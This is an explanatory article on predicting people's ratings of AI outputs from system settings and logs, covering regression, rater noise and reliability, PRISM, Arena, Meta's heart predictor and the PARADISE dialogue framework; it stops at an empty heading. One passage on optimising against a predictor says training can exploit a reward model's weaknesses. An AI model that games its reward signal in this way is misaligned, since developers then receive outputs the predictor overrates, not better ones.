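# Predicting Human Ratings of AI Outputs from System Settings, and Using the Predictions to Optimise Models

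## What a rating predictor is and what it is used for

A rating predictor is a statistical model that estimates how people would rate an AI system's output, so that developers do not have to ask people every time. To build one, developers collect ratings of many outputs, record facts about each output or the system that produced it, and fit a formula that predicts the rating from those facts. They can use the formula to interpret existing ratings, compare versions of a system before release, or train the system.

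A rating is any human judgement of an output. It can be a score on a scale, a choice between two answers, or a reaction such as a heart or a thumbs-up. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, participants typed a prompt, read replies from up to four language models and placed each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The follow-up study *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that the software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants. Reactions take less effort to collect but are rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold on a reply to leave a heart, and that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

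Some of the formula's inputs are controls, which are settings the developer can change directly, such as a length limit or the sampling temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words). Others are measured features, which the developer reads off the output or the log afterwards, such as word count or the number of turns in a conversation. PRISM has both kinds of input for length. Its designers told the models to keep replies under 50 words, which is a control, and the word count of each reply is a measured feature. The median reply was 57 words long in the data that Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, so at least half of the replies broke the limit.

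If ratings rise with a control, the developer can adjust it directly. Word count is a property of the output, so a developer who wants to raise it has to find a control that affects it, and that control will probably affect other things too. For example, an instruction to write longer answers may produce padding, whereas the long answers that people liked may have been long because there was more to say.

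Engineers were predicting people's ratings from system settings long before chatbots existed. In the decade before 1976, Bell Laboratories had several hundred volunteers take part in several thousand test calls with varying loss, noise and echo, and rate each one from excellent to unsatisfactory. *Models for the Subjective Effects of Loss, Noise, and Talker Echo* (1976) turned the results into formulas for planning telephone networks. A European successor, the E-model, appeared in 1996, according to ETSI's *Application and enhancements of the E-Model* (2004), and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) adopted it in 1998. It starts from the signal-to-noise ratio, subtracts a penalty for each kind of impairment, and converts the result into a mean opinion score (MOS), the average of many people's ratings of quality, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. In 1997, *PARADISE*, by Walker, Litman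 and colleagues, used regression to predict user satisfaction with telephone dialogue systems. The best-known successors today are reward models, which predict the score that a language model is trained to raise. In its simplest form, a reward model is still a regression, on the difference between the features of two answers, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Telephone planners used quantities that an engineer could set, PARADISE used measurements from logs, and a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA uses 4,096 unnamed numbers that the network computes from the text and that an engineer cannot set directly.

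### A straight line through five averages

To see how the simplest predictor works, suppose an assistant has a warmth dial that runs from −1 (curt) to 1 (effusive). The developer tries five settings, has people score the answers out of 100, and averages the scores at each setting.

| Warmth setting | Mean rating | Line's prediction | Error (rating minus prediction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50 | 53 | −3 |
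| −0.5 | 56 | 55 | 1 |
| 0 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| 1 | 57 | 61 | −4 |

Linear regression finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Here that line is predicted rating = 57 + 4 × warmth. The settings average zero, so the line passes through the mean of the five ratings, 57, at zero warmth. The slope is the sum of each setting times its rating, 10, divided by the sum of the squared settings, 2.5. A slope like this is called a coefficient, and here it means that each extra unit of warmth goes with 4 more points.

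R² measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in ratings the line accounts for. The squared errors in the table add up to 44. If the developer had ignored warmth and predicted 57 every time, the squared errors would have added up to 84. So R² is 1 − 44/84, or 0.48. The correlation, r, is a related measure that runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. With a single input, R² is r squared, so r here is 0.69.

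These numbers are respectable, but the line is still a bad guide to choosing a setting. It is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, because the ratings rise and then fall. A developer who followed it would choose the highest tested warmth and get a rating of 57, when a warmth of 0.5 would have given 62. A later section fits a curve, which matches these data far better. Real data curve in the same way. Möller and Ward, in *A Framework for Model-based Evaluation of Spoken Dialog Systems*, point out that very few turns in a phone dialogue can be as sure a sign of trouble as very many, and a straight line cannot represent that pattern. The line is even less reliable beyond the tested range. At a warmth of 2 it predicts a rating of 65, but there are no ratings near that setting. For the telephone model, ITU's *E-model Tutorial* lists a permitted range for each input and warns that nobody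 has validated the model outside those ranges.

The R² of 0.48 describes the fit to five averages, and individual ratings vary much more than averages do. Suppose that the single scores at each setting have a standard deviation of 20 points around their mean, and that each setting has equally many scores. The same line then has an R² of about 0.02 on the single scores, because it accounts for a variance of 8 out of a total of roughly 417. Averaging raises R² but barely changes the line. In a classroom dataset from Dartmouth's *Graph of averages regression line*, the correlation rises from 0.93 to 0.99 when averages replace the full data, yet the two regression lines almost coincide. The low R² is acceptable for a developer choosing a default for everybody, but not for one who wants to know whether a particular user will like a particular answer. A quoted R² therefore means little until one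 knows whether it describes averages or single ratings.

### Testing on ratings the predictor has not seen

A formula with enough coefficients can fit its data exactly and still predict poorly at new settings. For example, a formula with five coefficients can pass through all five warmth averages, for an R² of 1, and still be useless at a setting of 0.25. The standard safeguard is to test the predictor on held-out data, which are ratings that the developer did not use to fit it.

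Georgila's *Comparing Regression Methods for Dialogue System Evaluation on a Richly Annotated Corpus* shows how poorly a rating predictor can do on conversations it was not fitted to. The data were 1,006 conversations between people and eight travel-booking systems. Georgila fitted predictors on 500 of them, using 16 measured features such as call duration and speech-recognition errors, and tested them on the other 506. The predictors estimated each user's answers, from 1 to 5, to five questions about the call. Linear regression's predictions had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.35 with the held-out answers. More flexible methods reached up to about 0.5. Training on more conversations reduced the error, but it was still large for a scale that spans only four points. On the question about ease of the task, linear regression's typical error was 1.79 points with a fifth of the training conversations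 and 1.43 with all of them.

By contrast, Möller and Ward put the usual R² of PARADISE-style models at 40–50% on their own training data. The comparison is not quite fair to Georgila's predictors, since PARADISE averages several answers from each user into one score. R² measured on training data also always overstates, to some degree, how well a model predicts new data.

A held-out test shows only how well a predictor works on data like the test data. Georgila's test conversations came from the same eight systems as the training conversations, and a ninth system might behave differently. Walker and colleagues themselves warned researchers to be cautious about applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks.

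### Why an accurate predictor can give bad advice

Most rating data are observational, meaning they were recorded without anyone setting the inputs on purpose. The statistician George Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, called such data "happenstance data" and warned that a regression on them may forecast well and still be totally misleading about causes. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) give a medical example in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*. Among patients with heart failure, an earlier hospital stay can help predict death, but that does not mean refusing to admit patients would save lives.

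Ratings of AI answers have the same problem. In one PRISM conversation that Liu and colleagues reproduce, the participant asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, a small open model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. A regression fitted to many such cases that includes word count but not correctness will attribute some of the effect of correctness to length.

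Adding inputs does not always fix this. Suppose that raising the warmth setting also tends to make answers longer, and that people like the extra length. A regression that includes both warmth and word count holds length fixed, so its warmth coefficient leaves out the part of the setting's effect that comes through length. Hernán and colleagues describe a medical example in which smoking in pregnancy can appear to benefit small babies once analysts adjust for birthweight, because smoking itself lowers birthweight.

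The reliable way to measure an input's effect is to set the input deliberately and assign the settings at random. In the warmth example, the developer did set the warmth level. If prompts and raters were also assigned to the settings at random, the gap between 50 and 62 estimates the effect of changing the setting, including through anything else it changes in the text. An A/B test does the same with live users by randomly assigning them to different versions of a system.

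### Three uses, each asking more of the predictor

The least demanding use is to explain past ratings. Chen and colleagues did this with 29,347 PRISM replies from 21 models, comparing only replies to the same prompt. Replies one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, with the other features, the model and the position on the screen held constant. R² within conversations was 0.195 when the regression included only the model and the position, and 0.256 when it also included twelve text features. On held-out conversations, a similar regression put 65.8% of pairs of replies in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. This regression predicts weakly, but it can still show which features were associated with high ratings, and Chen and colleagues claim only an association. A model that explains well does not necessarily predict well, and Shmueli (2011), in *To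 Explain or to Predict?*, criticises many disciplines for assuming that it does.

Screening candidate versions before release is harder, because the predictor has to score systems that did not exist when people gave the ratings. Averaging over thousands of prompts helps somewhat, since errors on single answers can cancel out. At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a predictor, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a chatbot's reply would receive a heart. They ran ten versions of the chatbot's model on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average predicted scores with the change in hearts during live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. They propose blocking any version whose score drops, with separate checks on qualities such as factuality and safety.

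The result is impressive but narrower than it looks. With only ten data points, the true correlation could be from about 0.8 to 0.99, by the usual approximation. The correlation is between averages, so it does not show that P[Love] can predict which individual reply will earn a heart. Meta also had not trained any of the ten versions directly to earn hearts.

That last condition no longer holds when a developer optimises against the predictor, whether by searching for the setting with the best predicted rating or by training a model to raise the score. Liu and colleagues call the reward model a "surrogate objective" and note that training can exploit its weaknesses. Any search for the highest predicted score will find outputs that the predictor overrates as well as good ones. Accuracy on ordinary outputs gives little protection, since the search moves away from them. The warmth line is a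 small example of this. It is off by at most 4 points at any setting, but its largest error is an overestimate at the setting it ranks highest.

### Two ways of failing

The warmth line fails because its predictions differ from the ratings people would give. More ratings, better inputs or a curve in place of the line can reduce this prediction error, and comparing the predictions with new ratings will reveal it.

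A predictor can correctly forecast what people would say and still mislead the developer if the ratings have poor validity, meaning that they poorly reflect what the developer wants to know, such as accuracy, safety or lasting benefit. Möller and Ward argue that, for phone systems, even a model that predicts users' judgments of overall quality very well may not show whether a service is acceptable, since frequent callers may reject a smooth and sophisticated dialogue when all they want is speed. The problem is sharper with P[Love], which sometimes gives low scores to proper refusals of unsafe requests. Those scores are correct as forecasts of hearts, because users seldom send a heart to a system that has just turned them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety score.

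Held-out ratings cannot reveal this fault because they share it, so the developer also needs a measurement other than ratings. Han and colleagues used retention. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But this is also an observational association, and people can keep returning to a chatbot that doesn't benefit them.

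## How ratings are collected and how far they can be predicted

Developers get most of their ratings from paid participants, visitors to public comparison websites, people who take listening tests and users of their own products. The source determines whose opinions a predictor learns and affects how noisy the ratings are. Noise limits the accuracy of any predictor, however good its inputs.

### Where ratings come from

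For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about personal values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, the participant scored opening replies from up to four of 21 models. The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two more replies to score at each turn. PRISM contains 68,371 scores from 8,011 conversations. Chen and colleagues analysed the usable replies from opening turns, a total of 29,347 replies scored by 1,396 people.

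PRISM includes groups of about 300 people each from the UK and the US, roughly matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. The full sample, though, skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. PRISM also includes no models released after 2023.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects votes instead of scores. LMArena describes a tournament open to anyone, in which a user types a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models chosen at random. The user can choose either answer, declare a tie or call both bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the company's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena's announcement of the same milestone counted over 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and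 82 million votes. Researchers work with much smaller public samples. The release used in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) has 135,634 votes on 53 models, from April to July 2025, with prompts in 126 detected languages.

Arena's voters select themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by voting, so people with no interest in comparing chatbots are largely absent. The company's totals work out at about 12 votes per 100 conversations, although not every conversation is a comparison. A related dataset on models with web search, *Search Arena* (2025), gives some idea of who takes part. Its 11,650 users came from 136 countries, but 18.7% were in the United States and 9.9% in Russia, and 56.4% of the prompts were in English. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) instead recruited 23,404 people through Prolific, with separate groups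 by age, ethnicity and political affiliation. This corrects some of the imbalance, but only for the UK and the US.

In a listening test, people hear short recordings and score each one, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The average is called a mean opinion score (MOS). The Bell Laboratories tests were similar but used live calls instead of recordings. Organisers often require listeners to have normal hearing, wear headphones and be fluent in the language, so the scores can be a poor guide to how a synthetic voice sounds to someone with hearing loss, or through a cheap phone speaker.

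Reactions inside a product come from real use, but the lack of a reaction is hard to interpret. A message from Meta's chatbot that gets no heart may have pleased, bored or annoyed its reader. The data also leaves out people who have already stopped using the product.

### What distorts the numbers

Missing reactions bias the ratings when satisfied and dissatisfied users are not equally likely to react. Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied, and that 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users press a rating button. Then only 57% of the reactions will be positive. Collecting more reactions will not correct this, because they will have the same bias.

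Ratings can also cluster near the top of the scale. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, asked 115 Chinese-speaking users to rate a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. The mean was 4.23, and 84% of the 8,060 ratings were a 4 or a 5. When most ratings are already this high, they have little room to rise, so improvements are hard to detect. Accuracy is also misleading, because a predictor that labelled every reply "satisfied" (a 4 or a 5) would be right 84% of the time but never identify a bad reply.

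The steps on a scale need not be equal either. These users were instructed to give a 3 to a neutral reply without enough detail, a 4 to a helpful reply that could still improve, and a 5 to a reply with no obvious better alternative. Averaging the ratings gives the same weight to making an inadequate answer useful (3 to 4) as to polishing a good one (4 to 5).

The order of the answers may also matter. Arena assigns models at random, so the left and right answers should be equally good on average. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 English-language Arena votes, in which the left answer won 34% of the time and the right answer 35%. Position evidently has little effect on the totals there. It could matter more elsewhere, so the usual precaution is to randomise the order and include position as an input.

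People also use rating scales differently, so one person may give a 70 and another a 50 to an answer they like equally well. Unlike the other distortions, this one has a standard remedy.

### Giving each rater an offset

Suppose that a lenient rater, who averages 70, happened to score mostly warm answers, and a harsh one, who averages 40, mostly curt ones. An ordinary regression would credit warmth with much of the 30-point gap. A mixed-effects model avoids this by adding a term for the person:

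rating = intercept + effect of inputs + rater's own offset + error

The offset is how far a rater's scores tend to lie above or below everyone else's for comparable answers. The model assumes that offsets vary around zero with some standard deviation, which it estimates from the data. It then shrinks each person's offset towards zero, and shrinks it more when that person has given few ratings. With n ratings from a person, the estimated offset is that person's average deviation from the prediction, multiplied by

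n × (variance of offsets) / [n × (variance of offsets) + (variance of errors)]

If offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and errors have a standard deviation of 20, the multiplier is 0.5 for someone with four ratings and 0.9 for someone with 36. A person whose four ratings average 12 points too high gets an offset of 6, because the other 6 points could easily be chance. *PRISM-X* uses offsets of this kind to compare chatbots on a 0–100 scale.

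The method assumes that offsets are unrelated to the inputs. If lenient people tend to choose a warmer setting for themselves, the warmth coefficient will still include some of their leniency. In that case, comparing only ratings by the same person is safer. Votes between two answers do this automatically, because a harsh rater's offset lowers both answers equally and cancels out. However, a vote for the better answer doesn't show whether either was good, which is why Arena's "both bad" option is useful. It received 15% of the votes in Fradkin and colleagues' data.

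An offset does nothing about unequal steps or a ceiling. Ordinal regression handles both. It assumes that each rater has some continuous level of satisfaction, which the inputs raise or lower, and that the rating depends on which thresholds this level has passed. On a five-point scale there are four thresholds, and the model estimates their positions from the data. In the most common version,

log odds of a rating above k = effect of inputs − threshold k

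Suppose a change raises the log odds of a rating of 4 or 5 by 0.5. If 50% of ratings were that high before the change, the share rises to 62%. If 84% were, as in Wang and colleagues' data, it rises only to 90%. A linear regression would treat the smaller gain as a weaker effect, and it can predict impossible ratings such as 5.3.

Ordinal regression is better when the scale has only a few categories, when ratings cluster at one end, or when the developer mainly wants to reduce the share of bad ratings. For a 100-point slider or an average over many raters, linear regression is usually adequate and easier to interpret. The common ordinal model assumes that an input has the same effect at every threshold, which is not always true. For example, a safety filter might eliminate 1s without producing any extra 5s. Both ordinal and linear models can include rater offsets.

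### The limit that noise sets

Even a perfect model of what people think of an answer would not predict their ratings perfectly, because some of each rating is noise. Suppose that

rating = true score + noise

where the true score is the part that would recur if people rated the same output again. Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the ratings. If the noise is random, no predictor can anticipate it, so noise adds nothing to the covariance between predictions and ratings. But it does make the ratings more spread out, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Hence

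correlation with ratings = correlation with true scores × √reliability

A predictor's correlation with true scores cannot exceed 1, so its correlation with ratings cannot exceed the square root of their reliability. Its R² therefore cannot exceed the reliability itself. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.4, the best possible predictor has a correlation of 0.63 with them and an R² of 0.40.

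Averaging several raters raises this limit. The true score stays the same, while the variance of the noise falls in proportion to the number of raters, k. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = k × reliability / [1 + (k − 1) × reliability]

With five raters and a starting reliability of 0.4, the result is 2/2.6, or 0.77.

| Raters averaged | Reliability, and highest R² | Highest correlation |
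|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Going from one rater per output to five improves the reliability of the average rating far more than going from ten to twenty. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to collect ratings of new outputs than more ratings of the same ones.

The limit changes how to interpret a reported correlation. Georgila's best predictors of users' answers reached a correlation of about 0.5 on held-out conversations. If those answers had a reliability of 0.4, that is about 80% of the highest possible correlation, and better inputs could add little. If the reliability was 0.8, it is only 56% of the highest possible correlation.

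Reliability also depends on how much the outputs differ. If the true scores have a variance of 160 and the noise has a variance of 240, reliability is 0.4. If the developer then compares more similar versions and the standard deviation of the true scores halves, the variance of those scores falls to 40. Reliability drops to 0.14 and the highest possible correlation to 0.38, even though the raters are just as careful.

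In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people scored 300 answers from a version of GPT-2, a very small and old model, from 0 to 100. The average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. For nine raters, Spearman–Brown predicts a reliability of 0.996, the figure Tiwari reports. The outputs may explain this unusually high agreement, because the questions included mathematics and factual knowledge, and a model that weak probably gave many plainly wrong answers. One should not expect such agreement on two competent answers from current chatbots.

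Experts can disagree more than that even with a detailed scoring guide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated how safely chatbots responded to users who might be at risk of suicide. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The most common disagreement, in 27.5% of the cases where two clinicians differed, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

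The formula treats noise as independent between raters. If all the raters share a bias towards long answers, the formula counts that bias as part of the true score, and averaging over more raters will not remove it.

### Whether people repeat their own judgments

Agreement between raters is a sensible measure of reliability when they all judge the same thing, such as whether a reply is safe, but less sensible when the question is whether a user was satisfied. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a questionnaire on how reliable a chatbot seems to its user, argues that a second person can report only their own impression. Asking the same person again is a more relevant test of reliability in such cases.

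Few researchers have asked the same people to judge the same AI answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called the answer "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

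These figures imply a limit on how well choices can be predicted. Suppose a person picks the answer they usually prefer with probability p, independently each time. Two picks then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so someone who knew every participant's usual preference would still predict only about 80% of single choices. For strong preferences, the limit is about 85%. The calculation ignores ties, and the limit is lower if p varies from pair to pair. With only ten people, it is a rough guide at best. The predictor in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* got 72.8% of strong preferences right, which suggests some room for improvement, but much less than the gap to 100%.

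In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, one annotator tried, weeks later, to reproduce their own judgments of a conversation they had taken part in. They matched 80.5% of their yes/no labels but only 60% of their choices between two replies. They also matched 63.6% of the choices that other people had made in six other conversations. This is one person and one conversation, but it suggests that a user's first answer shouldn't be treated as settled fact. Even within a single session, people's scores and rankings in *PRISM-X* agreed on a favourite out of four chatbots only 68.8% of the time.

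PRISM contains some accidental repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly identical prompts and replies. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20%). One participant scored the same greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This example is extreme, and Ghafouri and colleagues took it from a group they had selected because the scores differed. They attribute the differences to the participant having no real opinion about a greeting. The participant may instead have scored the greeting relative to the other replies on the screen, which may have been better or worse each time.

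Ghafouri and colleagues also found signs that inconsistency is more than random noise. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent raters do tend to be more lenient, averaging across raters will not cancel the resulting bias. But part of the pattern could be a ceiling effect, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

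Repeatability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Tiwari had LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, score each of the GPT-2 answers three times. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the human average.

### Predicting the average person or one person

A difference in taste is noise for a developer who wants to know what people think on average. For one who wants to know what a particular user will think, it is part of what the predictor should capture. The two therefore face different limits, even with the same ratings. Suppose that single ratings have a variance of 400, made up as follows:

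| Source of variation | Variance | Highest R² with this and the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that everyone rates higher or lower | 160 | 0.40 |
| Harsh and lenient raters | 80 | 0.60 |
| Individual tastes in answers | 60 | 0.75 |
| Momentary noise | 100 | not predictable |

A predictor that uses only the answer can reach an R² of at most 0.40 on single ratings. Adding each rater's offset raises the limit to 0.60, but this does not help choose between two answers for the same user, because the offset is the same for both. Only information on individual tastes would help with that choice.

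Wang and colleagues' benchmark directly tests how well a language model can predict individual ratings. Users rated the replies in their own conversations, which were about planning recipes, gifts or travel, or about learning a skill. In the main version, the model received a summary of how the same user had rated replies in the other kinds of task, and a final step adjusted its scores to match the user's past ratings. On 6,474 replies, its predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best version without any personal history.

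Much of that gain may come from learning how generously each user rates in general. Copying the user's rating of the most similar earlier reply, without judging the new reply, gave a correlation of 0.33. A correlation of 0.36 corresponds to an R² of only 0.13. Nobody asked the users to rate the same replies twice, so one cannot tell how close this is to the limit set by the users' own consistency.

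Wang and colleagues then used the predictor to compare seven newer models. Each model wrote replacements for the same 300 replies, and Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest. These scores are predicted ratings, since no user read the new replies. Wang and colleagues recommend the benchmark for screening models before a study with real users, and the weak correlation is a good reason to use it only for that purpose.

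Individual tastes are hard to learn from a few ratings. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded length. Someone one standard deviation below average on this measure gave length only about a quarter of the usual weight. But the typical participant had held just six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights for length and other features separately from each half, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of 0.02. In simulations, the correlation was about that low even when the differences between people were real. Using personal information raised the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better predictor for everybody raised it by 1.11.

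Fradkin and colleagues are more optimistic, based on Arena's votes. They estimated how much tastes vary among users and used this to compare ways of choosing among ten models. If the best model were chosen for each prompt, users would prefer its answer to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the sample, 54% of the time. Choosing by the user's tastes as well would raise this to 65%, assuming the developer already knew those tastes exactly. In a simulation, learning them from 40 votes per user achieved 58% of the extra benefit from knowing them. Forty votes is far more than six conversations' worth of ratings. The 65% also comes from a fitted model of users' choices and has not yet been tested on live users.

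## Predicting satisfaction from dialogue logs

PARADISE, the method that Walker and colleagues at AT&T published in 1997, predicts satisfaction from dialogue logs, which take almost no effort to record. It is still in use, and a 2026 study applied it to an AI coding assistant.

### How PARADISE works

PARADISE predicts a user's answers to a questionnaire. The standard questionnaire, which Hajdinjak and Mihelič reprint in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), has eight questions. Topics include whether the system was easy to understand, whether it understood the user, whether the pace was right and whether the user would use it regularly. Each answer is scored from 1 to 5, so the total ranges from 8 to 40.

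The inputs are a measure of task success and a set of costs. To measure success, the researchers list the facts that the user and the system have to exchange. For a simple train timetable, these are the departure city, the arrival city, morning or evening, and the time of the train. After each conversation, the researchers compare the facts exchanged with the correct ones and compute a statistic called kappa:

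κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of facts that are correct, and P(E) is the share that would be correct by chance. Kappa is 1 when every fact is right and 0 when the system does no better than chance. Correcting for chance allows comparisons between tasks of different difficulty, since guessing one of two options is easier than guessing one of twenty.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data for two train-timetable agents, using error rates loosely based on real systems. Agent A asks the user to confirm what it heard before moving on. Agent B includes what it heard in its next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?") and relies on the user to object if it misheard. In 100 conversations each, with four facts per conversation, agent A got 79.5% of the facts right and agent B 59%. Chance agreement was 0.079 for both, so kappa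 is (0.795 − 0.079)/0.921 = 0.777 for agent A and (0.59 − 0.079)/0.921 = 0.555 for agent B.

These values depend on how chance agreement is calculated. Walker and colleagues pool all 14 possible answers, as though a system could mistake a city for a time of day, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this can inflate kappa. If a system can only mistake one city for another, or one time for another, chance agreement rises to about 0.32 and the kappas fall to about 0.70 and 0.40.

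Costs are things that users presumably want less of, such as time, turns and "repair" utterances that correct a misunderstanding. In the sample conversations, agent A needed 23 utterances to find an evening train from Turin to Milan, and agent B needed 10. Agent A is more accurate and agent B is quicker, so comparing them requires weighing accuracy against speed. PARADISE takes the weights from users' ratings.

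Utterances, seconds and kappa are on different scales, so the method first converts each input to a z-score:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / standard deviation of x

A conversation of 23 utterances, where the mean is 38.6 and the standard deviation 18.9, gets a z-score of −0.83. The predicted satisfaction is then

Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

where each cᵢ is a cost. Linear regression of the satisfaction ratings on the z-scores gives the weights α and wᵢ. In the worked example, 16 imaginary users rate their satisfaction from 1 to 6:

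| Average over eight users | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |
| Satisfaction | 2 | 3.5 |
| Predicted performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

The number of utterances drops out of the regression because it has a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs and adds almost no predictive power beyond it. The remaining formula is 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs). It gives agent B the higher score because these users minded repairs about twice as much as they valued accuracy. The difference between the agents is not quite statistically significant (p < 0.07). The formula accounts for 92% of the variation in satisfaction, but real users are much less predictable.

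### Fits to real conversations

In the same year, Walker, Hindle and colleagues, in *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, applied PARADISE to a system that read people their email over the phone. Six people used a version that led them through a series of narrow questions, and six used a version that let them ask for messages in their own words. Each person had three conversations, which gave 36 in all. The fitted formula was

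Performance = 0.63·N(speech recognition accuracy) − 0.32·N(user turns)

and it accounted for 42% of the variation in satisfaction. Task success dropped out. This does not mean that the users didn't care whether they got their messages. They completed the task in 33 of the 36 conversations, so the regression had only three failures to learn from. A PARADISE weight reflects how much an input varied in the data as well as how much people care about it, and an input that hardly varies cannot earn a large weight.

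The formula gave the version that asked narrow questions a higher score, 0.21 against −0.21, because that version recognised speech better. But the questionnaire totals for the two versions did not differ significantly. With only twelve people, a few who were easy to please or spoke clearly could shift the result.

Task success varied much more in the train-timetable system that Litman and Pan describe in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*. Twenty people held 80 conversations with it. Half of the users could say "change strategy" when the system kept misunderstanding them, and they succeeded in 80% of their tasks, compared with 55% for the others. Their average satisfaction was 31.6 out of 40, compared with 26.7. In a PARADISE analysis, the measures that this option affected were also the main predictors of satisfaction.

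### New users and new systems

PARADISE saves effort only if a formula also works on conversations without ratings. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000), in *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Performance*, fitted formulas to part of the data from two dialogue systems and tested them on the rest, varying the system, the experimental conditions and the kind of user. They concluded that the formulas "generalize well across the two systems" and called them a first approximation to a general model.

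Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, found that a formula predicted ratings much less accurately for users it had not been fitted to. They used 84 conversations with a system for controlling lamps and a video recorder, and 197 with a restaurant guide. With a formula fitted to all users, R² was 0.58 for the first system and 0.47 for the restaurant guide. It fell to 0.20 and 0.24 when they predicted each user's ratings from a formula fitted to all the other users.

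They argue that the formulas are still more useful than these figures suggest, because someone testing a system wants to know the average rating of each version. In the home-control experiment, they deliberately introduced errors into the speech recognition. Both the real and the predicted average ratings fell quickly once the system recognised fewer than 73% of words correctly, so a developer would have set the same minimum accuracy from either. With the restaurant guide, the predictions reproduced a sharp drop in ratings for a synthetic voice but missed the smaller difference between two recorded human voices.

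This is the effect of averaging again. But the test held out users, not versions. The fitting data included other people's conversations at every level of recognition accuracy, so this test is weaker than predicting the ratings of a version nobody has tried.

A much larger dataset did not raise R² by much. Yang, Li and colleagues collected over 5,000 ratings of calls to a Pittsburgh bus-information line for *Collaborative Filtering Model for User Satisfaction Prediction in Spoken Dialog System Evaluation* (2010). They split the data into ten parts and predicted the ratings in each part from the other nine. Linear regression on ten measured features had an R² of 0.27, and their best method had an R² of 0.39. That method groups similar conversations and fits a separate regression to each group. It does this once with features of the system's behaviour and once with features of the caller's,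 then blends the two predictions.

The improvement makes sense because satisfaction with this bus information line is not linearly related to the number of turns. The system asks for a route, an origin, a destination and a time, and confirms each one. Calls with fewer than ten system turns tended to fail and got low ratings, so a formula that always predicts higher satisfaction for shorter calls overestimates their ratings.

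The ratings in this study also came from onlookers, crowd workers whom Yang and colleagues paid to read transcripts and judge the system. Agreement between workers (kappa) was below 0.3 on the two satisfaction questions and about 0.5 on whether the caller had got the information. A predictor fitted to these ratings predicts a reader's opinion of a call, which could differ from the caller's.

### Criticisms of the method

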